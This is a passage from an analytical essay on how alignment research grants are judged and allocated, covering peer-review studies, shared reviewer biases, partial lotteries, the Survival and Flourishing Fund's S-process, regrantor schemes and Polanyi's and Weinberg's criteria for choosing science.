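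Boudreau and colleagues had a professional librarian label each proposal with keywords from the standard list used to index medical papers. They measured a reviewer's distance from a proposal by how little its keywords overlapped with those of the reviewer's papers. The closest reviewers gave marks about one point lower than the most distant ones. This is a large effect, since marks had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. The researchers had assigned proposals to reviewers at random, so distance itself must have caused the difference.

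The paper attributes specialists' lower marks to their noticing flaws that others miss. Ranking the proposals by the closest reviewers' marks instead of everyone's moved proposals by an average of 32 places out of 150. Part of this shift was noise, but the two rankings of the best proposals differed even more once the closest reviewers' individual quirks were removed, which suggests that the specialists were seeing something real. The experiment did not follow the research afterwards, so it can't rule out that they were too harsh.

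This effect could easily mislead an alignment panel. Suppose an interpretability researcher gives the postdocs' probe 6.5, and an alignment researcher with little economics gives the economists' contracts 7. The difference may exist only because the first reviewer knew the subject and the second did not. The effect also complicates calibrating two reviewers on proposals from a subject between their fields. If the learning theorist works on the mathematics of auctions and the economist doesn't, the economist may score auction proposals higher because they are unfamiliar, without being more generous in general. The shared proposals need to be about equally far from both reviewers' expertise.

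Outside such an experiment, reviewers usually know whose proposal they are reading, and may favour people whose work they like. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, looked at this in NIH committees. The difficulty is that a reviewer could support a familiar applicant out of bias or because the reviewer knows the work is good. An invented example shows how the two differ. These are the chances of funding for four kinds of applicant:

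| | Weaker proposal | Stronger proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No close reviewer | 20% | 30% |
| A close reviewer | 30% | 50% |

A close reviewer raises even the weaker proposal's chance by 10 points, which is bias. But the gap between the two proposals' chances also grows, from 10 points to 20, because the reviewer's expertise helps the committee tell the stronger from the weaker.

Li treated reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's work. But applicants whom reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so she compared applicants who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who presumably have more influence than temporary ones. In an appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, she checked that these applicants were of similar quality. For example, applicants cited by two permanent members looked much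 like those cited by two temporary members. If applicants cited by more permanent members still had a better chance of funding, the likely cause was the extra influence of their close reviewers. Li could then see whether that influence helped all applicants equally or helped the stronger ones more.

She found that close reviewers were both more biased and better informed, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. A funder that excludes everyone with a connection to the applicants may therefore choose worse research.

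Specialists were harsher in one study and kinder in the other, perhaps because the reviews were run differently. The medical school's reviewers worked alone on anonymous proposals, whereas NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together. Alignment funders can't easily hide names, since they judge applicants partly on their track record, so they should probably worry more about favouritism than about harshness. Li's result is a reason to keep reviewers whose own work is close to the proposal, but a biased reviewer has far more influence on a panel of three than on an NIH committee, which can have 30 or more members.

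The two studies show that some scientists know more about a proposal than others do, as Polanyi thought. Neither compared scientists with laypeople, so they don't show whether a well-informed program officer would judge proposals as well as a scientist.

### Mistakes that averaging cannot remove

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. When they all make the same mistake, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and the formula counts it as reliability.

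Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.2, half of it due to the quality of the proposal and half to a taste that all the reviewers share, such as a preference for a fashionable method. The average of twelve reviews then has a reliability of 0.75, but quality and taste each account for 37.5% of the variation in the averages. A second panel from the same field would produce similar marks, and the funder would take this as confirmation that the first panel had judged quality accurately.

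The medical school experiment suggests one such shared preference. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the marks, but the most novel fifth got clearly lower marks. From the least to the most novel, the estimated difference was 2.7 points. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomly assign novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel research may really have worse prospects on average. If it doesn't, the penalty is a bias that reviewers share, and adding reviewers would not remove it. The economists' proposal might be penalized in this way because it combines contract theory with sabotage by AI systems.

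Reviewers also seem to give more weight to a proposal's risks than to its strengths when they score it. *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* reports this result from an experiment with mock comments on proposals. Weighting risks this way is sensible for someone trying to avoid wasting money, but a funder looking for a few large successes may want the opposite.

Averaging reviewers' scores also hides disagreement, which scientists find informative. When Carson and co-authors asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects, the researchers preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. This preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best. Applying it to earlier simulations of NIH review would have changed the decision for about 10% of projects. ARPA-E's program directors have a similar preference for proposals with one enthusiastic reviewer. However, these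 preferences don't necessarily identify the projects that will succeed.

Shared mistakes are the main problem with using AI systems as reviewers. A funder could have a language model score all 800 applications twelve times at little cost, and the average would be very stable. But all twelve scores would come from one model, with the same training and blind spots. In the invented example above, the average would be as consistent as one from twelve reviewers, but perhaps no more accurate than a single reviewer's score. Using different companies' models would help only to the extent that their mistakes differ.

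An AI reviewer is also hard to test. If the funder compares its scores with those of human reviewers, a close match shows only that the AI has learned their preferences, including any prejudice against novelty. The funder could instead compare its scores with the results of old projects, but the model may have read about those results during training. A fair test would use new proposals, record the scores before anyone makes a decision, and wait several years for the results.

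### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognise sound proposals but can't rank them, a funder might stop trying to rank them. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall suggest that reviewers identify the top 20% of proposals and the funder then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. *Research Funding: the Case for a Modified Lottery* makes the same argument at greater length. By 2016, New Zealand's Health Research Council was using a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

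The 1% figure overstates the evidence for a lottery. In the analysis by Fang and colleagues, each percentile point by which a grant's score was worse went with about 9.6 fewer citations. Suppose a funder can afford half of the proposals in the top 20%. The average percentile score would be about 5 if it chose the best-scoring half and about 10 if it drew lots. The lottery would therefore yield about 5 × 9.6 = 48 fewer citations per grant, or about 16% of the average in Li and Agha's data. The real loss may be smaller, since part of the link between scores and citations may come from changes over time in how often scientists cite one another. But a funder that has already paid for the scores has little reason to ignore them.

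A lottery makes more sense if it spares reviewers some work. With 101 shortlisted proposals and money for 60, as in AISI's first round, a board could spend one day choosing the 20 best and rejecting the 21 weakest, then pick 40 of the remaining 60 at random. That would save the second day, and perhaps some of the reviews. It would also protect novel proposals and unknown applicants in the middle group from the board's prejudices, though not from those of the first readers.

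The draw would also give the funder a fair comparison group, which an alignment panel can't create by choosing carefully. The 20 proposals that lost would be as good on average as the 40 that won, so the funder could follow both groups and see how much difference its money made. The reviewers could score the middle group before the draw and keep the scores sealed. After three years, the funder could open them and check whether the higher-scoring winners had done better.

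One round of 40 projects would not be enough to settle this, because only a correlation of about 0.3 or more would stand out clearly from chance. In the NIH data, the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, a funder would need to follow about 1,000 grants, and would first have to decide what to count as success.

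## Giving the decision to more people

A funder can use a lottery instead of ranking the proposals that reviewers can't agree on. It can also give each judge part of the budget to allocate, so the judges don't have to agree. Several AI safety funders do this with people who have other jobs, which gives them many more judges without hiring more program officers.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money for the investor Jaan Tallinn and recruits a new group of grantmakers, called recommenders, for each round. Tallinn developed its method, the S-process, with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for simulation, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

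For each application they investigate, recommenders estimate how much good the first dollar would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. They discuss their estimates in a series of meetings and may change them. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders, based on how far he trusts each one's judgement. A program then simulates the spending. Everyone takes turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that point, as Mowshowitz explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. The result is a recommended sum for each applicant, which Tallinn can still change or refuse to pay.

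Suppose the three invented proposals reach two recommenders: Ines, an interpretability researcher, and Omar, an economist. The funder trusts them equally and lets each direct $150,000 in steps of $50,000, though the real calculation uses much smaller steps. The table shows how much each recommender values successive payments.

| Payment | Probe: Ines | Probe: Omar | Theorem: Ines | Theorem: Omar | Contracts: Ines | Contracts: Omar |
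|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Second | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Ines makes the first payment to the probe, which she values at 10.
2. Omar makes the first payment to the contracts project (8).
3. Ines makes the second payment to the probe (9).
4. Omar makes the second payment to the contracts project (7), because he values the first payment to the theorem at only 6.
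5. Ines makes the third payment to the probe (8).
6. Omar values a third payment for contracts at 2 and a fourth for the probe at 3, so he makes the first payment to the theorem (6).

The postdocs get $150,000, the economists $100,000 and the mathematician $50,000. If the funder had averaged the two sets of marks and made the six payments with the highest averages, the postdocs would have got $200,000, the mathematician $100,000 and the economists nothing. In the S-process, Ines can decline to fund the economists but cannot stop Omar from funding them.

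The method also avoids the problem of strict and generous markers. If Omar halved all his marks, nothing would change, because the program compares them only with one another. But somebody still has to compare the fields, and the funder now does this by deciding how much money each recommender directs. If the funder gave Ines $250,000 and Omar $50,000, the probe would get $200,000 and the other two projects $50,000 each.

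Recommenders can try to game the system by marking down a project they expect someone else to fund. In the example, if Omar marked the theorem 0 in the hope that Ines would fund it, his last payment would go to the probe and the mathematician would get nothing. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation with Manifund's founder Austin Chen, Habryka says the funder should decide last partly to catch such manipulation. Chen warns that an AI system edited the transcript.

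### One recommender is enough

Twelve recommenders took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process in the second half of 2024, six in a main track and three each in tracks on freedom and fairness. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts the recommended funding at $19.86 million. It says the system favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

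The list of grants partly supports this. Of its 80 recipients, 54 got money from only one of the three tracks. Timaeus, the alignment group, got $343,000 from the main track only, and MIRI got $54,000 from the freedom track only. But recommenders in the other tracks did not necessarily think these groups were bad. The tracks had different subjects, and recommenders may have passed over a group because others had already funded it.

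The fund also simulated an extra recommender whose estimates were the average of everyone's, and recommended $1.69 million on that basis. Three organisations received money only this way, including The Future Society, which received $97,000. Presumably several recommenders liked them a little, but none enough to put them first.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million. It planned to have twelve recommenders in the main round and to hold separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. The process takes six to eight months. Recommenders must skim every eligible application but don't have to evaluate them all.

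Chen says this can mean reading hundreds of applications. Skimming 500 at three minutes each takes 25 hours, not counting time to investigate any of them. Habryka thinks the rule makes no sense, because recommenders should be able to ignore subjects they cannot judge. But the rule gives an unusual proposal twelve chances to interest someone. If recommenders read only applications in fields they already knew, a proposal from an economist would be read only if one of them knew economics.

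### Regrantors

Manifund leaves most decisions to its regrantors, each of whom can spend a budget without anyone else's agreement. A regrantor who works on interpretability might already know the two postdocs and could decide after one conversation. The grant can then arrive within days, but if the regrantor misses a flaw in the experiment, there may be nobody else to notice it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also has regrantors, whom it calls speculators. They make grants to applicants waiting for the main round, and an applicant normally needs one of these grants to enter it. In past rounds, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had one. Recommenders can also admit applications without one, but they rarely do.

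This arrangement allows a rough check on the speculators. In 2024, the recommenders' final sums covered $3.99 million of what speculators had already paid out and fell short of it by $0.85 million, so by this count the recommenders endorsed 82% of the money. But the entire $0.85 million went to seven organisations on the published list, so the 82% seems to leave out any speculation grants to applicants for whom the recommenders recommended nothing. More than half of the $0.85 million went to a laboratory at the Australian National University, which had received $480,000 and for which the recommenders recommended $32,000. The comparison also shows only whether the two groups agreed, not how the projects turned out.

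Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a rival platform with a similar arrangement in 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (2026) gives the example of a regrantor who pays a project $10,000. If the next round allocates money to the project, the first $10,000 goes back into the regrantor's budget. A regrantor who predicts the later judges' decisions well can therefore keep making grants. This rewards good judgement if the later judges are right, but it discourages regrantors from backing projects that those judges would dislike. To soften this effect, Habryka encourages funders to refund part of the money when a project almost succeeded in the round.

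A funder's organisers can also take back some of the independence they gave regrantors. Habryka, who was about to launch a competitor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, told Chen that the fund had blocked speculation grants to all advocacy organisations in its latest round, which held up money for about 25 groups. He guessed the total was between $3 million and $10 million. The decision did not directly affect research projects.

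### Part-time fund managers

The Long-Term Future Fund uses part-time managers to make small grants, roughly $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. A standing group of managers can remember what an applicant promised last time, unlike recommenders who change with every round. But as of summer 2026, the fund had not published a report on its payouts for a long time, so outsiders had little recent evidence about its choices.

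A group that averages its votes is also less open to unusual ideas than the S-process. If one ARM Fund manager gave the economists the top score of 5 and two others gave them 0, the average of 1.7 would probably fall short of the fund's threshold. In the S-process, the enthusiastic manager could have funded them anyway.

The two funds are now trying both methods, with each putting about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka expected that round to distribute $15–25 million and produce recommendations by 22 October 2026, with a new round every three months. The platform imports recent applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, so people who applied to that fund may reach more judges without filling in another form.

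Lightcone Commons lets its judges, called evaluators, specialise. They need 40–50 hours to get started and at least 20–30 hours per round, and they receive 2% of the money they direct. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, or at least $500 an hour if they work the minimum hours. That should attract busy experts. But evaluators earn more by persuading funders to follow their recommendations now, whether or not the projects succeed years later.

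### Grantmaking.ai's public database

Grantmaking.ai tries to help donors who have no contacts in the field. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes a public database of organisations, researchers and projects that work on extreme risks from AI. Staff write profiles from public sources, and the people profiled can add their finances and current needs. Experienced reviewers publish their favourite projects with reasons, and other users add comments or endorsements. A donor with $500,000 should be able to find about 15 projects that several people they trust consider excellent and short of money.

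To test the database, its builders opened a $1 million grant round in June 2026, offering $5,000 to $50,000 per grant. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) names three reviewers: Gavin Leech, who has a doctorate in AI and co-founded a research company; Ryan Kidd, the head of MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster. They promised priority to applications that arrived by 13 July and aimed to finish by 28 July. The builders set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to regrant. The remaining $900,000 would pay for 18 to 180 projects.

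The postdocs' $200,000 project is too large for this round. The mathematician could apply for three months' salary to estimate how quickly a small network forgets its safety training, without first finding an institution to handle the money, because Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* accepts applications from individuals. It requires them to post public progress reports every quarter. If they do, anyone will be able to compare the reviewers' comments with the results, which funders rarely allow.

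The comments, however, may be less informative than they look if users endorse a project only because they read someone else's enthusiastic review. A reader suggested collecting initial views in private and seeing how they changed after discussion. The builders considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another, but decided against it for the first round. They also admit that users might treat the site as a popularity contest, that bad reviews could steer money to harmful projects, and that public criticism could hurt people.

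People are also less candid when they write in public. A former supervisor might tell a program officer on the phone that a postdoc never finishes anything, but would be unlikely to post that under their own name. The site offers donors access to some private comments for this reason, which makes it less open but probably more useful.

### AI in screening

Funders have started using AI systems to help these part-time judges. An organiser of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, commenting on Habryka's announcement, says the fund introduced between five and ten uses of AI this year. In one, an AI system compares recommenders' notes with a checklist of seven features that made past notes useful, and suggests improvements. Habryka told Chen that every round has included an AI recommender. The fund's 2024 results list no money under the AI recommender's name, so it may have served only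 for comparison.

At Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads and labels each application when it arrives. Evaluators then get AI tools and a generous allowance for running language models, to use as they like. Grantmaking.ai hopes that AI systems will eventually sort applications, update profiles and detect when a group is running out of money.

Finding documents and updating profiles seem fairly safe uses, because a person can check the result. Summaries are riskier. A summary of the economists' proposal could leave out that they drop Carroll's assumption about sabotage, which is the only thing that makes the project new. An evaluator who read only the summary would reject the proposal as a repeat of known work. Agreement among several evaluators also means less if they all used the same tool.

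### What the extra judges add and cost

Habryka argues that full-time grantmaking makes people worse judges because they no longer do things themselves. Collins's outdated answer about underground detectors gives him some support. But many part-time judges are not researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's named recommenders for 2024 included two bloggers, Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. They may judge organisations well, but neither is an obvious choice to assess a proof in learning theory.

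Having more judges helps unusual ideas most, and an invented example shows the price. Suppose each judge has a 30% chance of wanting to fund a good but unusual project, and a 5% chance of wanting to fund a harmful one by mistake. If twelve judges decide independently, the chances that each project gets money are:

| Who must support it | Good, unusual project | Harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| The only judge | 30% | 5% |
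| Any one of twelve | 99% | 46% |
| Any two of twelve | 91% | 12% |

Letting any one judge fund a project gets nearly all the unusual ideas funded, but also almost half of the harmful ones. Requiring a second supporter prevents most of the harm and loses few good projects. Real judges influence one another and don't all study every application, so the differences would be smaller. A funder could still reasonably let one judge fund the mathematician, whose worst likely result is a useless theorem, and require two for work that might speed up dangerous AI capabilities.

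The S-process has no such rule, though discussion may change a recommender's mind and Tallinn can refuse a grant. Recommenders may also publicly disown a grant. Of the 80 recipients in 2024, only the Charter Cities Institute had its grant disowned, by two recommenders. In Lightcone Commons, nobody can block another funder's grant.

The same freedom makes favouritism easier. In the S-process, a high mark from one friend can be enough to get an applicant funded, whereas a committee that averages its votes would dilute it. Only six of the twelve recommenders in 2024 let the fund publish their names, so outsiders cannot check the others' ties to the 80 recipients. In an earlier round, recommenders voted on declared conflicts, and those with a conflict could not fund the organisation concerned. At grantmaking.ai, Kidd must know many likely applicants through MATS. Li's finding about close reviewers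 suggests that this is a good reason to ask him, but with only two other reviewers, his preferences could decide a large share of the grants.

Part-time judges also have less time for each applicant. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's own grant programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, funded 42 of 654 applicants. The programme rejected some of the others because nobody could examine them in enough depth or because of complicated conflicts of interest. More judges would help only if some had the right expertise and enough free hours.

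Applications leave out some of what a judge needs to know. If Muehlhauser's private information about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees was right, a recommender could have read their applications carefully and still reached the wrong answer. Lightcone Commons may help by letting funders and evaluators read one another's assessments, but evaluators can restrict who sees theirs, and will probably do so most often when the information is damaging.

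Adding judges also takes their time away from other work. An evaluator who joins Lightcone Commons and takes part in four rounds will spend at least 120–170 hours in the first year. Ten of them will spend 1,200–1,700 hours, about one person's working year. For the same number of hours, a funder could hire another program officer, who would learn to judge grants but do no research. The ten evaluators would know more fields between them and would each lose only three or four weeks, but if they are leading alignment researchers, their time may be some of the most valuable in the field.

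None of these funders appears to have published a comparison of how its grants turned out under different rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could start with its 2024 list, by having independent researchers compare what the 54 organisations funded by only one track have achieved with what the 23 funded by two or three tracks have achieved. The groups differ in size and subject, so the comparison would need care. But if the organisations funded by one track had as many outstanding successes per dollar, that would be the best evidence so far for letting a single enthusiastic judge decide.

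## Whether Polanyi's conditions hold in alignment research

Letting a single enthusiast decide works only if some enthusiasts can recognise good research, and adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Polanyi thought scientists as a body met both requirements, but he was describing mid-twentieth-century academic science. His argument depends on researchers being able to judge some of the work in adjoining fields, sharing standards with their neighbours, and being numerous enough to correct one another. It also depends on research aiming at knowledge rather than at a purpose set outside science.

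### How closely the agendas adjoin

Alignment researchers do not agree on how to divide up their own field. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes competing breakdowns of the problem, differing names and contested hypotheses. It also reports a data-driven survey in which Kirchner and colleagues found five clusters in the alignment literature:

- agent alignment, on systems that learn to act in a real or simulated environment
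- tool alignment, on systems that classify, predict or generate, including most work on language models and interpretability
- foundational work, on theories of agency and decision-making, including MIRI's agent foundations
- value alignment, on extracting human preferences and stopping AI systems from acting against them
- AI governance, on the social and political side of advanced AI

The probe for false answers and the bound on forgetting both belong to tool alignment, since both concern language models. But few people who build probes could check the learning theory proof behind the bound, so two researchers can work in the same cluster and be unable to judge each other's methods. The economists' contracts fit none of the clusters well.

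The chain of overlapping expertise that Polanyi's argument requires may run mostly outside alignment. An interpretability researcher can usually judge experiments on how models learn. The people who run those experiments can follow some of the theory of training, and the theorists can judge other work in learning theory. Some learning theorists also study auctions run by computers, and auction specialists can judge work on contracts. Standards of merit could thus pass from interpretability to contract theory without anyone in between working on alignment. They reach foundational work less easily. MIRI's problems often belonged to no academic subfield, although logicians and specialists in online learning could still assess the theorems.

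*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how much researchers mix across a neighbouring divide, between AI safety, which includes alignment, and AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the harms that AI already does. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 of the selected papers, or 9.5%, had keywords from both. Among people with more than one paper in the set, 83.1% of co-author links joined people on the same side. With two sides of similar size, chance would give about half.

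That figure probably exaggerates the divide. About 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network had published on both subjects, and the 83.1% seems to hide them. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with their own side. For each link across the divide, this makes 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.8 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.1 within ethics, so the share of links within a side is

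(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%.

The three percentages are consistent only if every link is classed as safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either left out authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one side. Authors with mixed records are the people best placed to compare the two sides' standards.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the sides depends on a few brokers, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few authors having many co-authors, which has little to do with the divide. Distance is better evidence of separation, and it shows a real but modest gap. Within five links, 16.9% of pairs from opposite sides were connected,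 compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

Relying on a few brokers would still be a problem for Polanyi, because they would pass their personal tastes along the chain with the standards, and there would be too few other people to offset those tastes.

The study is weak evidence of a break in the chain. Co-authorship is a stricter test than Polanyi's, since a chemist can judge a physicist's paper without writing one with a physicist. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, and it does not compare one alignment agenda with another. For proposals that use the methods of an established discipline, the chain probably holds well enough for reviewers to judge merit.

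### Standards of merit

Safety researchers test AI systems by attacking them to make them fail, while ethics researchers audit them for bias and look at how people use them. Roytburg and Miller trace the division between the two groups to two arguments. Some critics of safety research say that speculation about extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. The dispute is mostly about what deserves study, and neither argument concerns errors in the other side's papers. The two sides could therefore agree about merit and still want to fund different work.

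In the reviews of MIRI's HOL paper, too, a specialist was impressed while advisers doubted that the problem mattered. But disagreements about the future also affect how plausible a proposal seems, which is part of its merit. The physicists who ignored Lord Rayleigh's claim about hydrogen atoms relied on a theory of matter that nearly all of them accepted. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a much more capable AI system would behave. An assumption may look absurd to one researcher and obvious to another, and they cannot settle the disagreement by experiment because nobody has built such a system.

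Even agreement would not be enough for Weinberg. In his 1963 essay, reprinted in *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he says that a referee asks whether a paper follows the rules of a scientific community, not whether those rules are valid. He adds that authors and editors in a narrow specialty may be "all tainted with the same poison". He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's warning that a branch of mathematics far from its empirical source may split into many insignificant details and become "baroque". Von Neumann thought this could be avoided if neighbouring subjects kept closer ties to experience, or if people with exceptionally good taste guided the work.

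The warning applies with some force to foundational alignment research, which is partly about a kind of machine that does not exist yet. It applies less to the bound on forgetting, because anyone can test the bound by fine-tuning a small network and counting the broken rules. If the mathematician spent ten years refining the theorem without such a test, learning theorists might keep admiring it after it no longer described real models.

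### Independent judges

Twenty judges are worth much less than twenty if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let each judge's error have variance *σ*², and let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two judges. The average of *n* judges has an error variance of

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent judges would have an error variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

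*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, is 0.3, which is a guess, 20 judges are worth 3.0 independent ones and 1,000 are worth 3.3. One outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a whole independent judge, three times as much as another 980 people from the same circle, if the funder weighted the outsider's opinion properly. The small number of alignment researchers therefore matters less than how correlated their errors are.

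Alignment researchers probably have a good deal in common. Many work at one of a few AI companies or came through the same training programmes, and a large share depend on one philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund together gave $451 million in 2025, and about 89% of it came from Coefficient Giving, though this total leaves out governments, companies and smaller funds.

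Polanyi did not think the number of funders mattered, so long as each followed scientific opinion. But he assumed that scientific opinion existed before the funder consulted it. In a young field, the funder also affects who works in it, and so whose opinion it can consult. Suppose a field has 60 experimenters and 40 theorists, who all recommend their own kind of work. Ten researchers leave each year, in proportion to their numbers, and the funder pays for ten replacements. If it divides the new posts according to the recommendations, experimenters remain at 60% indefinitely. If it gives all the posts to the majority's choice, they reach 64% after one year and 86% after ten. The funder follows scientific opinion in both cases, but the mix of researchers does not depend on which kind of work is better.

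Polanyi relied on universities to prevent this because he saw them as places where scientists could form opinions "free from corrupting intrusions and distractions". A researcher at an AI company knows things about training that few academics can find out, but also has a career reason to prefer methods the company can use. Mathematicians and economists with permanent university posts are more independent, and they can judge two of the three invented proposals on their merits.

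A journal with standing referees would help in a different way. Weinberg thought that a healthy scientific literature, in which researchers criticise one another openly, gave society some assurance that the science was valid. Published reviews would show an alignment funder which referees had found real errors and which had praised weak work. They would not make the referees independent, though, and the formula above would apply to them too if the journal recruited only from the circle that writes for it. An editor could reduce *ρ* by sending each paper to one referee from alignment and one from the parent discipline.

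### A purpose from outside science

Alignment most clearly fails Polanyi's condition about purpose. Polanyi called the aim of steering science towards public benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical". Hartl traces this conviction to a 1935 conversation in which the Soviet leader Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi that science existed to serve practical and economic needs. Polanyi answered by separating pure science from applied science. He contrasted the history of mechanics, in which Kepler and Newton wanted to understand nature, with that of artificial lighting, in which inventors wanted to produce light cheaply. Alignment is more like lighting, because its funders want safe AI systems and would presumably stop paying if the systems were already safe.

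Polanyi thought it was impossible to guide science, partly because British universities ignored attempts to guide them. In July 1946 the heads of the universities wrote in a memorandum that they would welcome more government guidance on meeting national needs, but Polanyi never heard anyone at Manchester mention it. But when AISI offered money for alignment research, it received hundreds of applications, including some from economists and mathematicians, so funders can evidently persuade scientists to change subject.

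But the applications do not refute Polanyi's point that nobody can foresee which discoveries will be useful. All 60 of AISI's grants could lead to excellent papers and no safer systems. His example of relativity and the atomic bomb, though, only partly supports him. He points out that a dozen or more major discoveries had to come first, but governments directed the last steps through a wartime project with a single purpose. Steering research seems to become possible once scientists know roughly which problems remain.

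Alignment researchers disagree about which problems have to be solved, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb agreed on what they were trying to make. People who expect dangerous AI systems soon may feel that Polanyi's exception for emergencies covers them, but a funder who declared an emergency would still not know whether to pay for a probe or a theorem.

The line between pure and applied science is also less sharp than Polanyi's argument needs. *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* raises an objection from *Pasteur's Quadrant* that a study's depth is separate from its purpose, so research can be basic and applied at once. The bound on forgetting might be both a new theorem and a rule for engineers. Polanyi's account of who can judge a theorem would still apply to it, but he doesn't explain who can judge whether the rule would prevent harm.

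### Weinberg's internal and external criteria

Weinberg's essay appeared in *Minerva* the year after Polanyi's and takes up the question Polanyi left open. American government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and Weinberg expected that society would soon have to choose between fields. He objected to leaving the choice to panels of specialists, where "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Specialists know who the good researchers are and whether a plan will work, he said, but they share an enthusiasm for their subject and always ask for more money for it.

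He gave specialists two internal criteria, which only people who know the field and its researchers intimately can apply. One is whether the field is ripe, meaning ready for rapid progress. The other is whether its scientists are competent. He added three external criteria and considered them more important:

- Technological merit: the research is necessary for some technical end that people have already decided is worthwhile.
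- Scientific merit: the research contributes to neighbouring sciences and illuminates them.
- Social merit: the research serves human welfare and values.

Weinberg's use of "scientific merit" is narrower than Polanyi's. It is close to what Polanyi called systematic importance, so their lists of criteria overlap more than the labels "internal" and "external" suggest. Polanyi argued that scientists in neighbouring fields can judge a field alongside its own members. Weinberg went further and argued that they must, because people inside a field cannot say how much it matters to the rest of science.

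His remedy was to put people from a neighbouring field on every panel. Low-energy physicists would help judge high-energy physics, people from nuclear energy would help judge low-energy physics, and people from conventional energy would help judge nuclear energy. This chain resembles Polanyi's, except that it ends with people who run power stations. An alignment funder could do the same. A researcher who experiments on fine-tuning would sit on the learning theory panel, and an engineer who fine-tunes models for customers would sit on the panel for experiments. Opinions about relevance could then pass up the chain to learning theory, much as opinions about merit pass between neighbouring scientists in Polanyi's account.

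### The bound on forgetting

The table applies the five criteria to the mathematician's proposal. The answers are invented, and different people have to give them.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | Do the mathematical tools exist yet? | A learning theorist thinks that they do, if the new data resemble the original safety data |
| Competence | Can this mathematician use them? | Two former co-authors say yes |
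| Technological merit | Does anyone need the bound? | An engineer would use it to decide when to repeat a model's safety tests, if it covers 2,000 steps |
| Scientific merit | Would it help neighbouring fields? | Researchers who study how networks forget old tasks would build on the proof |
| Social merit | Would it spare people harm? | It would prevent some accidents but would not stop anyone who removes safety training on purpose |

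The learning theorist and the engineer may both be encouraging without noticing that they mean different things. Ruth, the more hopeful of the two invented advisers, expected a bound of *p*ₜ ≤ 0.01 + 0.0001*t* on the chance of a broken rule, which stays informative for almost 9,900 steps. At the engineer's 2,000 steps, however, it guarantees only that

*p*ₜ ≤ 0.01 + 0.0001 × 2,000 = 21%.

A company that wanted at most 5% could rely on the bound for only 400 steps. The proposal could therefore get high marks for ripeness and competence and a low one for technological merit without either adviser making a mistake. The funder learns that the theorem is too weak only by combining the theorist's knowledge of the constant with the engineer's knowledge of the threshold. The funder could then ask the mathematician to aim for a constant ten times smaller, which would keep the bound within 5% for 4,000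 steps.

Weinberg might have funded the theorem anyway. He strongly favoured supporting competent science on a small scale even if it scored zero on every external criterion, as society supports artists and musicians, and one mathematician's salary is certainly small. But he was thinking of a society that wants some science for its own sake, and a donor trying to prevent disasters has less reason to be so generous. Weinberg counted the talented people that research occupies as well as the money it costs. If the mathematician would otherwise work on a more useful problem in alignment, funding the theorem also means losing a year of that work.

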